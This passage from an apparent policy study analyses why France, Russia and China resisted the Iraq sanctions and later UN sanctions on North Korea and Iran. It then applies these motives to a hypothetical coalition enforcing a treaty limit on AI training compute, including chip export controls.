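On 26 March 2002, Russian sources said the talks had "taken a turn for the worse" and complained that the Americans were ignoring Russia's traditional trading interests and releasing contracts too slowly. Two days later the negotiators reached an agreement. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Sanctions Proposal on Iraq Gets a Boost* reports that the United States agreed to unblock over $700 million of the $860 million in Russian contracts still on hold at the end of 2001. That sum may include some of the January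 releases, so adding the two amounts could count some contracts twice.

Resolution 1409, which the Council adopted on 14 May 2002, also dropped the 2001 plan's border controls and its list of approved oil buyers. Wagner (2002), in *UN Security Council Overhauls Iraqi Sanctions Regime*, attributed the retreat on smuggling to Iraq's neighbors, who profited from smuggling. Without these measures, the Russian oil traders who had appealed to Putin could carry on as before.

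The new import rules were still a real change, because delay now favored the importer. UN staff had ten working days to register a contract, and weapons experts had ten more to check it for items on the list. If they did not act in time, the goods were approved. Listed items went to the 661 Committee, whose members could still block them, but these too were approved if the Committee took no action within another ten working days.

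All fifteen Council members voted for the resolution. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002) lists France, Russia and China among the resolution's sponsors. Iraq accepted the resolution two days later. Iraq's threats against Russia may have become less credible by then, because the United States was openly considering an invasion and Iraq could not easily risk alienating its strongest supporter on the Council.

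Russia's acceptance supports Sawers's account more than Greenstock's. The resolution had no end date and did not explain how Iraq could get the sanctions suspended. According to RFE/RL (2002), the United States had agreed to consider a comprehensive settlement that would clarify the suspension process. Russia had demanded clear terms for three years and got only a promise to consider them, while its commercial gains were far more definite.

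There are two reasons not to treat this as proof. Negotiators often settle the most important questions first and haggle over contracts last, so the final dispute may not reveal the main motive. The threat of war had also grown. In *US and Russia*, Baker (2002) quoted a Moscow military specialist, Alexander Pikayev, who thought Russia was making concessions on sanctions in the hope of postponing or averting an American attack, which supports the unilateral-force explanation. Another analyst, Dmitri Trenin, thought Russia expected an attack and wanted a new Iraqi government to honor its obligations to Russia, which supports the commercial explanation.

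Concern about unilateral force explains the timing of Russia's acceptance better than its refusal in 2001. Russia did link the earlier negotiations to American and British bombing, but the British draft did not authorize force. Carne Ross, who handled Iraq at the British mission to the UN, told the Iraq Inquiry that Russia's obstruction had made Washington more suspicious of the Council. American officials who already wanted to bypass the UN could point out that the Council had failed to pass even a reform that would have eased sanctions. Russia may have wanted to keep the United States working through the Council, but if so, its refusal was a mistake.

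The agreement also left a large gap in the sanctions, because Britain and the United States had won a unanimous vote partly by giving up the controls on Iraq's illegal income. Jack Straw, then British foreign secretary, later wrote that the resolution "stood no chance of plugging the gaping holes" in the sanctions. Lord Wilson, a former head of the British civil service, told the Iraq Inquiry that Prime Minister Tony Blair had been disappointed by the concessions to Russia.

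### The argument over ending the sanctions in 2003

In mid-April 2003, a week after American forces took Baghdad, President George W. Bush asked the UN to lift the sanctions. Russia replied that the Security Council should first be certain that Iraq had no banned weapons, according to press summaries collected by Global Policy Forum. Council members also worried that ending the sanctions would give the United States full control of Iraq's oil. The reverse veto now worked against the United States, because France, Russia or China could keep the sanctions in place by vetoing a resolution to lift them.

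France took a middle position, proposing on 22 April to suspend the civilian sanctions immediately and lift them formally only after inspectors had reported on Iraq's weapons. This would have given Iraqis relief while preserving the Council's say over what came next. Russia said it did not oppose lifting the sanctions but wanted the Council to follow its own resolutions.

Lost trade is an obvious explanation for the delay. Once the Oil-for-Food Programme ended, Iraq's new rulers would choose its suppliers and oil buyers, and they had little reason to favor Russia or France. The first American draft allowed four months to close the Programme. The final text, Resolution 1483, allowed six, which gave companies more time to complete contracts the UN had already approved, a protection Russia had wanted.

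But the final terms were poor for a government that cared mainly about money. The resolution did not protect Russian or French claims to oil fields, and it shielded Iraq's oil revenue from most creditors until the end of 2007. France and Russia still voted for it on 22 May. They may have thought they could get nothing better, since American troops controlled the country and a veto would not have restored any contracts.

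Russia also turned down, or at least did not take, a chance to trade its position for money before the war. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Putin's chief of staff held three days of talks in Washington in early 2003, after months of bargaining over Iraq's debt and future oil contracts. Russia opposed the invasion anyway, perhaps because it did not trust American promises. According to Murray (2009), a former British ambassador and critic of the war, a member of the Iraq Inquiry invited Greenstock to agree that France and Russia had opposed the war only from national and personal interests, and he declined.

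A refusal to legitimize the invasion explains the outcome less well. Resolution 1483 recognized the United States and Britain as occupying powers and let them direct the spending of Iraq's oil revenue. A government determined to deny the invasion any legal benefit should at least have abstained. France and Russia could say that recognizing an occupation, with its legal duties, was different from approving the war, but they also accepted the occupiers' control over how the oil revenue was spent.

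Concern for the Council's authority explains the most. Both governments wanted the Council to decide when the sanctions ended and UN inspectors to judge whether Iraq had disarmed. Russia's draft of June 2001 had likewise made the suspension of sanctions depend on inspectors returning. They got only part of what they wanted. The resolution created a UN representative in Iraq and provided for the Council to review the arrangements within a year, but it only promised to revisit the inspectors' mandate. Both governments seem to have preferred a modest role for the Council to none.

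France's proposal supports the humanitarian explanation fairly well, but Russia's position does not. Most Iraqis still depended on food from the Programme, so it made sense to wind it down gradually. There was no comparable humanitarian reason to keep the trade ban until inspectors had searched the country for weapons. Russia had argued for years that the sanctions were harming civilians, and Saddam could no longer profit from their removal.

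The delay did little harm, however. The Council had restarted the Programme on 28 March, and it ended the sanctions about five weeks after Bush asked. Russia's conduct in 2001 and 2002 is much stronger evidence, because Russia held up freer civilian imports for more than ten months.

The table rates how well each explanation predicted what the governments did in these two episodes:

| Government | Commercial | Humanitarian | Sovereignty | Unilateral-force |
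|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Held in 2001–2002, weaker in 2003 | Failed | Mixed: demanded a way out, then accepted reform without one | Mixed: may explain its concessions in 2002 |
| France | Mostly failed, though it sought oil investment | Mostly held | Mostly failed: did not insist on a way out in 2001–2002 | Mixed: defended the Council's role, then accepted the occupation |
| China | Held weakly: small contracts, released as it agreed | Held weakly: accepted relief that also suited its trade | Mostly failed: accepted reform without a way out | Barely tested |

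## The same three governments in other sanctions cases

In 2001 and 2002, Russia responded to the Iraq sanctions much as a government protecting its exporters would. Iraq may have been a special case, because it owed Russia billions of dollars and was promising it oil fields. If money usually motivated Russia, France or China, it should also explain how they treated sanctions on other countries. Political scientists have studied how governments in general respond to sanctions, and in two later cases, North Korea and Iran, the three governments had different amounts at stake.

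### Which countries undermine sanctions

The American political scientist Bryan Early studies "sanctions busters", countries that keep a sanctioned state supplied. Some trade more with the target, while others give it aid at their own expense. Early argues in *Busted Sanctions* that commercial interests mostly drive the trade and political interests mostly drive the aid. Governments prefer to trade where they can, because trade makes money.

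Early tested his ideas on nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002, using a data set from Gary Hufbauer and colleagues and his own measure of which countries were undermining the sanctions through trade. He reported in Cato Unbound's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (2014) that a single such country made the sanctions 30 percent less likely to succeed in a given year and made the United States 7 percent more likely to give up. Countries that could earn more from the target were less likely to join the sanctions.

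In an earlier article, *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, Early compared a realist theory of this trade, based on security and rivalry, with a liberal one, based on commerce. He went on to develop the liberal theory. *Sanctions Enforcement*, an online text, quotes his later conclusion that rich democratic allies of the United States, such as Britain, Canada and Japan, appear most likely to undermine its sanctions through trade, using the alliance as cover. Adversaries such as the Soviet Union and China appear more likely to undermine them through aid.

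These results make commercial interest a sensible first guess at any government's motive, but they don't fit Iraq well. France is the kind of ally that Early would expect to choose trade, yet in 2001 it supported the main part of smart sanctions after Iraq had halved its purchases of French goods. Russia sold to Iraq but did not subsidize it as the Soviet Union might have, perhaps because it could no longer afford to.

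Early studied American sanctions, many of which had no UN backing, whereas trade under the Oil-for-Food Programme was legal. His measure also reflects what a country's companies did, which may differ from what its diplomats wanted. Traders may enter a market sooner when sanctions are already failing, so part of the 30 percent could result from the failure rather than cause it.

### What holds a coalition together

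Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) examines why countries join sanctions. She combined game theory with statistics on 99 cases since 1945 and four case studies, one on British sanctions against Argentina during the Falklands War. According to Diebold's summary, other countries cooperate when the leading country's commitment is credible. That credibility depends mainly on whether the leading country will bear heavy costs itself and whether an international institution is involved.

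Statistical studies had produced a puzzling result: sanctions with more participants worked no better than sanctions by one country, and sometimes worked worse. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, used Hufbauer's cases from 1914 to 1990 to examine whether the target's concessions varied with how many countries cooperated and whether an international organization supported them. His main test covered 110 cases and accounted for other influences, such as the cost to the target.

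His estimates imply the scores below. One country acting alone scores zero, and a positive score means that larger concessions were more likely. The units have no everyday meaning.

| Cooperation from other countries | No international organization | Backed by an international organization |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | −0.59 | −0.16 |
| Modest | −1.19 | +0.16 |
| Significant | −1.78 | +0.48 |

(Drezner coded cooperation from 1, for none, to 4, for significant. Each step subtracts 0.594 from the score. An organization's backing subtracts 1.396 once but adds 0.915 multiplied by the level of cooperation.)

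Larger informal coalitions did worse than smaller ones, but large coalitions backed by an organization did somewhat better than a country acting alone. The right-hand column is less certain because only 24 of the cases had such backing and the figure of 1.396 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Drezner blames the failures on backsliding. Eight days after President Jimmy Carter announced an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980, the other main exporters promised to limit their own sales. The Soviets then offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price, and Argentina dropped out. Australia and Canada also began to sell more, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tons that year. Drezner argues that an organization can prevent this by compensating members that waver, reassuring each that the others are holding firm, and giving leaders an answer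 to lobbyists at home.

The commercial explanation predicts Argentina's choice, but it doesn't explain well why some members of a coalition leave and others stay. All the exporters faced much the same temptation to profit, and most held out until someone else had given in. Iraq is also a difficult case for Drezner, because the UN backed those sanctions and three of its most powerful members still turned against them. Both he and Martin drew heavily on the Cold War, when the Security Council rarely imposed sanctions.

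### Thirty years of speeches

Peez and Scherzinger (2025), in *Russia and China in UN Security Council Debates on Sanctions, 1992–2023*, followed the permanent members over a much longer period. They collected 6,044 Council speeches that mentioned UN sanctions and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, label each one as supportive, neutral or opposed. These are the results for Russia and China:

| Period | Russia: supportive | Russia: opposed | China: supportive | China: opposed |
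|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 43% | 33% | 29% | 55% |
| 2000–2009 | 52% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 2010–2019 | 32% | 47% | 26% | 34% |
| 2020–2023 | 17% | 66% | 29% | 42% |

France was comparatively neutral on sanctions in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but from the mid-2000s it supported them almost as strongly as the United States and Britain did.

The model's labels matched those of human readers on about three-quarters of a test sample of 100 speeches, so small differences in the table mean little. China also spoke on sanctions no more than 17 times in any year before 2019. In his book on Chinese diplomacy at the UN, Joel Wuthnow argued that China's spoken objections largely disappeared in the 2000s. Peez and Scherzinger see no such clear trend, although their figures show opposition falling from 55 to 30 percent.

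Of the three governments, Russia changed its position on sanctions the most. In the late 1990s it objected to the sanctions on Iraq and wanted to ease those on Yugoslavia, but it supported sanctions on UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola. In 2000 it led the negotiations on sanctions against Ethiopia and Eritrea. Peez and Scherzinger date its turn against sanctions to between 2011 and 2014, when NATO intervened in Libya under a Council resolution, civil war spread in Syria, and Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia for annexing Crimea.

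China's objections were more consistent and more selective. It accepted sanctions on UNITA, al-Qaeda and the Taliban, which did not conflict with its view of state sovereignty. But in 2007 it vetoed a resolution on political repression in Myanmar that contained no sanctions, and in 2008 it vetoed sanctions on Zimbabwe. Its ambassador said that events there had not gone beyond "the realm of internal affairs".

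Elected Security Council members from outside the West supported UN sanctions in 55 percent of their speeches and opposed them in 11 percent. If sanctions as such violated sovereignty, weaker countries should have objected at least as much as Russia and China, since they are more likely to be sanctioned. However, many of these governments depend on Western aid or trade, which may have softened what they said.

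### North Korea

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test. France, Russia and China voted for them and for each later resolution that tightened them. In 2017 they agreed to ban North Korean exports of coal, seafood and textiles. China had been buying most of these goods, so it gave up some trade, though only a small share of its total. Russia had very little trade with North Korea to lose.

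In December 2019 Russia and China circulated a draft resolution that would have lifted the bans on North Korean exports of seafood, textiles and statues and let North Koreans keep working abroad. They revived a version in 2021 but never put either draft to a vote. They presented the proposal as relief for civilians, and this argument had some merit because fishing and garment-making employed ordinary people. But the exports would also have earned foreign currency for the North Korean government, and Russian and Chinese employers had been using North Korean labor. Russia and China also hoped to encourage talks between Pyongyang and Washington, which were then failing.

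In May 2022, Russia and China vetoed tougher sanctions on North Korea. By October, when North Korea fired a missile over Japan, the argument resembled the earlier one over Iraq. Peez and Scherzinger record that the Russian delegate said American proposals for further sanctions threatened North Korea's citizens, while the American ambassador accused two Council members of protecting Kim Jong Un.

Russia's next veto, in March 2024, is harder to explain by concern for civilians, because it did not let any more food into North Korea. It ended the UN panel of experts that had reported on sanctions violations since 2009, while China abstained. Russia could close the panel because its mandate had to be renewed every year. Russia could not end the sanctions this way, because they had no end date and any other permanent member could veto a resolution to lift them.

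Russia had voted to renew the same panel a year earlier, but had since begun to receive North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine. Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, notes that the panel's last report confirmed several Russian violations of the sanctions. Russia said it wanted regular reviews of the sanctions and a time limit on them, a demand much like the one it had made over Iraq. It probably meant this, but the timing suggests it also wanted to stop the panel from reporting on its arms deals. That motive has more to do with war than with trade or debt, so the commercial explanation doesn't cover it.

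### The snapback rule

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear program, and all three governments again voted for them. In 2015 Iran made a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit the program in return for sanctions relief. Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and suspended the sanctions.

The Americans and Europeans worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. *CRINK Diplomatic Ties*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the "snapback" mechanism as a way around such a veto. Any party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously violating it. The Council then had thirty days to vote to continue the sanctions relief. If it didn't, for example because a permanent member vetoed the resolution, the old sanctions returned.

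The snapback rule worked like the reverse veto, but this time the Council had chosen it deliberately. France had wanted a similar rule for suspending the Iraq sanctions in 1999. Russia and China voted for the snapback rule even though it meant they couldn't veto the return of sanctions. In exchange they got immediate relief for Iran and an expiry date of 18 October 2025 for the whole arrangement if nobody had used the rule by then.

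France, Britain and Germany triggered the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired. Russia and China replied that the three had no standing to trigger it and proposed extending the nuclear deal until April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). The extension failed, with four votes in favor (Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan), nine against, including France's, and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned the next day.

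### How fully the restored sanctions apply

Most Council members say all the UN sanctions on Iran are back in force. These freeze Iranian assets, ban arms sales and restrict the missile and nuclear programs. Russia and China say the sanctions ended for good in October 2025 and do not bind them. Enforcement has depended on which governments choose to carry it out.

The committee meant to run the sanctions on Iran has barely functioned. According to a draft report described in Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), it held no meetings between late September 2025 and early June 2026. It let through 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, and each time Russia and China wrote to say they did not recognize the committee. Their opposition apparently blocked an American update to the list of sanctioned people and companies, the appointment of eight experts to monitor violations, and the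 draft report itself.

On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the experts' mandate for a year. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that eleven members voted for it and two abstained. The vetoes ended the panel, which had had no members since the snapback restored it. *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force Despite Panel* (2026) quotes the British ambassador as saying that the sanctions still bind every member state. Even if Britain's reading of the law is right, the UN now has no experts to report who is breaking them.

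The United States accuses Russia of doing so. In a statement carried by VOA, the American government broadcaster, an American ambassador said that Russia had bought missiles from Iran and, in January 2026, supplied it with attack helicopters. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) quotes another American diplomat, who said Russia and China meant their vetoes to "stifle reporting" on their own dealings. The Russian ambassador said that the resolution had no legal basis because the snapback had been illegal.

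After Russia closed the North Korea panel, the United States and its allies set up a monitoring team outside the UN. They may do the same for Iran. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reported on 1 October that Washington was seeking a new monitoring body. Such a team can publish evidence, but Russia and China are unlikely to cooperate with it.

### What stayed constant for each government

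The recent conduct of Russia and China is weak evidence of what they wanted in the 1990s, because their circumstances have changed so much. In 1998 Russia had just defaulted on its debts and needed Western lenders. By 2025 it had been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine for three years, was under heavy Western sanctions, and was getting weapons from two of the countries it was protecting. China's economy had grown many times over, and China had less reason to fear American displeasure. Cases closer to the 1990s, and behavior that stayed the same through these changes, are better evidence.

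In the late 1990s and 2000s, Russia supported sanctions in several African conflicts where it had little money at stake. This fits the commercial explanation and counts against the idea that Russia objected to outside interference in general. But the commercial explanation does not fit Iran in 2010, when Russia voted for an arms embargo and then cancelled a sale of air-defense missiles worth about $800 million. Its relations with Washington were improving at the time, and it did get something in return, since the United States had lifted sanctions on Russia's state arms exporter shortly before the vote. After 2011, when relations were much worse, Russia opposed sanctions even where it had almost no trade to protect.

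Relations with Washington therefore predict Russian behavior across these cases better than trade does. They also fit the Iraq dispute. Russia gave way in 2002, after relations had improved, and got its blocked contracts released as part of the bargain. The commercial motive was probably real, but how far Russia pursued it seems to have depended on what it wanted from the United States. Russia has also repeatedly asked for an end date on sanctions against Iraq, North Korea and Iran. This is the best evidence for the sovereignty explanation, though a government that wants to protect a partner for any reason would ask for the same thing.

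Libya partly supports the unilateral-force explanation. Russia and China abstained on the 2011 resolution that authorized force to protect civilians, and NATO's campaign ended with the overthrow of the government. As with Iraq in 1998, Russia had reason to think that Western governments would interpret any resolution it let through more broadly than it intended. But the Libya campaign came too late to explain a refusal in 2001, and Russia kept voting for sanctions on North Korea until 2017.

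**China.** Commercial interests don't explain China's record well, because it accepted bans on North Korean goods that its own companies were buying. It had business interests in Myanmar and Zimbabwe, which may have influenced its vetoes of resolutions on those countries, but its objection to interference in internal affairs fits the cases more consistently. China could accept sanctions meant to stop a weapons program but object to those that seemed aimed at changing a government. This would explain why it disliked the Iraq sanctions more as Washington talked openly of removing Saddam Hussein.

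China has also been reluctant to block the Council alone. Russia joined it in the vetoes on Myanmar and Zimbabwe, and in 2024 China let Russia veto the North Korea panel alone. Jacques Chirac's private prediction in 1998 that China would "remain on the outside" fits this pattern. This reluctance makes it easy to mistake China's preferences for indifference.

France criticized the Iraq sanctions but later restored sanctions on Iran, so a general dislike of sanctions cannot explain its position in the 1990s. Commercial interests explain little either. In 2012 France pressed the European Union to stop buying Iranian oil, although Iran was one of Peugeot's largest markets. France's use of the snapback to restore sanctions in 2025 is a much weaker test of those interests, because American sanctions had already driven most French companies out of Iran and France had little business there left to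 lose.

In August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, and France refused to recognize the attempt. Five years later France triggered it. Iran's nuclear program had advanced a great deal in between, which could by itself justify the change. But France had also objected in 2020 that a country outside the deal had no right to use its rules. Over both Iraq and Iran, France was willing to punish a state that broke its obligations, but it resisted when Washington tried to decide alone when and how to do it.

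## What each explanation predicts for sanctions against a banned AI program

France, Russia and China seem to have turned against the Iraq sanctions for partly different reasons, and a coalition against a banned AI program would probably include governments with each of their motives. It would have to find out, in much less time than the Iraq coalition had, which members wanted money, which wanted clear rules and which distrusted Washington, because an offer that keeps one member in might not keep another.

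### One scenario

Suppose most major powers have agreed not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training adjusts a model to fit large amounts of data, and the number of operations roughly indicates how capable the model will be. One state, the target, openly starts a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit. The coalition refuses to sell it chips, rent it computing power in foreign data centers or lend it money. Some members say they will use force if these sanctions fail.

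Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose this limit in a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than people until it is safe. They calculate that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, if the target starts with 4,000 such chips, a number invented for this scenario, its run will take about forty weeks. If somebody sells it 12,000 more at the end of week ten, it can finish in week eighteen. At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, the extra chips would cost only about $375 million, so one fairly small seller could cut the time the coalition has by more than half.

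No treaty or Security Council resolution sets a binding limit of this kind today. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, but it does not forbid the training. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building agreement between countries. The heads of several leading AI companies have backed slower development but have not settled the details.

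The United States and China have made a few arrangements of their own. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

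The scenario therefore assumes an agreement that the American government would probably refuse now. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United States sees no need for global controls, while China does not object to international oversight within the UN. Some lawyers think the practical problems are manageable. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders could verify and audit limits on advanced AI development.

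### Who would leave first, and why

The table applies each explanation to the scenario. The speeds are rough judgments from the Iraq case and other sanctions.

| Explanation | Who leaves first | Trigger | Speed | Early sign | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | The supplier with the most to gain from the target | A generous offer from the target | Weeks | Chip imports outgrow the supplier's own data centers | Compensation, or a share of other members' markets |
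| Humanitarian | A government whose public sees civilians suffering | Hospitals or food imports fail | Months or years | Complaints to the target as well as the coalition | Civilian exemptions, with a way to pay |
| Sovereignty | A government that fears the same treatment | New demands, or a leading member breaking the limit | Objections at once, refusal within months | Requests for an end date and equal rules | Defined exit steps and one limit for everyone |
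| Unilateral-force | A rival of the member most likely to attack | Sabotage or an air strike without joint approval | Days | Disputes over wording that might authorize force | A joint decision before any attack |

A government with a commercial motive could leave the coalition as quickly as Argentina left the 1980 grain embargo, because it needs only a good offer. A government whose companies supply chips could also stay in the coalition but stop checking where those chips went, so the other members would learn more from shipping records than from its speeches.

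Compensation for lost business might be cheaper than it would have been over Iraq. Only Iraq could offer a French company the Majnoon oil field, but as long as AI chips are scarce, a supplier that refuses to sell to the target can sell the same chips to someone else. The coalition could guarantee those sales, which would cost it little unless the chip market collapsed.

A ban on new chips would cause little hunger or disease. Cutting off remote computing could do more harm if the target's hospitals and banks run their software in foreign data centers, and a broad ban on finance would come closest to the Iraq sanctions. A civilian exemption would therefore have to include a bank account the target could pay from, which Iraq lacked at first. Even without an exemption, a government that abandoned the sanctions on humanitarian grounds would probably do so too late to affect a forty-week run,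 because the harm would first have to occur and somebody would have to document it.

Civilian exemptions could also let the target reward friendly governments, as Iraq did under the Oil-for-Food Programme, if it could choose which country supplied its medical computing. The coalition could avoid this by buying civilian services through a joint office that gave each member a fixed share of the business, though that would be slower and more expensive than letting the target choose its own suppliers.

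If sovereignty was the motive, sanctions against an AI program need exit terms, which are harder to write for AI than for missiles. Inspectors can watch a bulldozer crush a missile, but a trained model is a set of files, and nobody can prove that the target has deleted every copy. If the sanctions last until the target proves this, they will never end, and a government that dislikes open-ended sanctions will have a good case against them.

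In 1999, France, Russia and China backed a plan for Iraq that relied on monitoring for new weapons. The coalition could take a similar approach and lift most sanctions once inspectors controlled the target's large groups of chips. This would be risky because a surviving copy of the model could still be dangerous, but running a very large model for many users also takes many chips.

A government that mainly fears unilateral force would start to worry before anyone attacked. If the coalition used a phrase like "serious consequences" in its first statement against the target without saying who would decide on them, it could cause the same suspicion as the Council's warnings to Iraq did. Members could settle this in the original agreement by listing the evidence that would justify an attack and the votes needed to approve one. Some governments might then refuse to sign, but the others would learn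 this before a crisis.

### Paying a supplier to stay

An example shows how much depends on the motive. Suppose a supplier state values membership in the coalition at $2 billion a year, mostly because the ban makes it safer, but gives up $4 billion a year in trade with the target by staying. A government with a commercial motive counts the full $4 billion as a loss. One with a sovereignty motive counts only $1 billion because it cares less about its exporters, but it would want $10 billion a year to accept rules that have no end date and do not apply to everyone.

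The coalition can pay the supplier $3 billion a year, rewrite the rules, or do both. The supplier stays if its total is above zero.

| Coalition's offer (all figures invented, in billions of dollars a year) | Commercial motive | Sovereignty motive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 − 4 = −2, leaves | 2 − 1 − 10 = −9, leaves |
| Payment of 3 | 2 − 4 + 3 = +1, stays | 2 − 1 − 10 + 3 = −6, leaves |
| End date and equal rules | 2 − 4 = −2, leaves | 2 − 1 = +1, stays |
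| Both | 2 − 4 + 3 = +1, stays | 2 − 1 + 3 = +4, stays |

The same payment would keep the supplier cooperating if its motive is commercial, but not if it objects on grounds of sovereignty. Unless the coalition changed the rules, it would have to pay a government concerned about sovereignty more than $9 billion a year to cooperate. Changing the rules would cost no money, but the coalition's leaders would have to accept limits on themselves, which they might dislike more than paying.

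Payment is also less reliable than the table suggests. If the target raised its offer by $2 billion, the commercial supplier's total would fall from +1 to −1, and the coalition would have to pay more. A target that expected its new model to transform its economy or its army could keep raising its offer for a long time. Other suppliers would also notice the payments, and if four of them demanded the same terms, the bill would rise from $3 billion to $15 billion a year.

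The coalition would not know whether a supplier government wanted money or an end date, but it could offer each separately and see which one worked. The offer the government accepts is better evidence of its motive than the one it requests, because a government that wants money may ask for an end date if that seems more respectable.

### Resistance to American chip controls

American export controls are the closest existing parallel to the coalition's ban on chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It uses these controls partly to stay ahead of a competitor, and they do not enforce any international limit. Other governments therefore have less reason to support them than they would have to support the coalition's ban, so their resistance to the controls is a somewhat pessimistic guide to how they would respond to the ban.

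Companies have resisted the controls for commercial reasons. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in 2025. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make equipment that chip factories need, adopted related restrictions in 2023, after months of American persuasion. A delay of months would matter a great deal in a forty-week crisis.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers for buying chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The protests fit the commercial explanation, but they also fit the sovereignty explanation, because the tiers would have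 treated friendly countries unequally. Dropping the rule satisfied both objections, so it does not show which mattered more.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls by renting remote access to chips in a third country when they could not legally import them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer there belongs to a qualifying American company.

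The rule is much looser than the draft treaty. Its threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 758 H100s by the conversion in Scher and colleagues' definitions. That many H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about fifteen days, so a Chinese company could rent enough computing power to reach the treaty's limit within a few weeks without triggering this license requirement. Data centers that already served such companies have ninety days to obtain a license, nearly a third of the target's forty weeks.

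Governments in Southeast Asia have mostly cooperated. Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, told its data centers to comply with the US rules on AI chips (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A Thai vice minister said Thailand did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" and would examine data centers more closely (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Indonesia was reviewing the rules and asking industry about their effects. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*, 2026).

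Malaysia's large investments gave it less reason to object loudly than their size suggests, because they are worth little without American chips. Iraq awarded the profitable contracts itself, but the United States and its allies control most of the valuable AI chips, so a government that only wants money has good reason to stay on their side. This would change if the target or one of its friends could supply comparable chips.

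These reactions came within days of the announcement, before anyone had lost much business. More resistance may follow, since Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider challenging the threshold in comments to the American government, which are due by 19 January 2027.

Companies may also behave differently from their governments. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region. It denies wrongdoing. Ang reports that Indonesian officials who raided one subsidiary found unused server racks with no chips in them. The alleged shipments were worth twenty times as much as the 12,000 chips that would let the target finish in week eighteen. In the scenario, smuggling through a cooperative country could do as much damage as a government openly leaving the sanctions, and compensating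 that country's government would not necessarily stop the smuggling.

### Equal access and AI sovereignty

China's public objections to the November rule closely match the sovereignty explanation. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", a Chinese term for US attempts to apply its law to other countries' companies. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

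This is weak evidence about how China would behave as a member of a coalition, because here China is the country being restricted, and a sanctioned government nearly always appeals to sovereignty. The commerce ministry also mentioned development, so China was not hiding its economic interest.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states more generally that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and opposes unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. China had a strong commercial reason to take this position, having lost access to the best American chips a year earlier. But if China sincerely holds this position, it should accept a limit that binds American companies equally and that an international body administers. China's openness to UN oversight is consistent with this. The United States has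 not offered such a limit, so China has not yet had to give anything up for the principle.

French leaders use "AI sovereignty" in a different sense, mostly to mean that France and Europe should not depend on American or Chinese technology. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in AI in France. France and China signed the summit's declaration on open and inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

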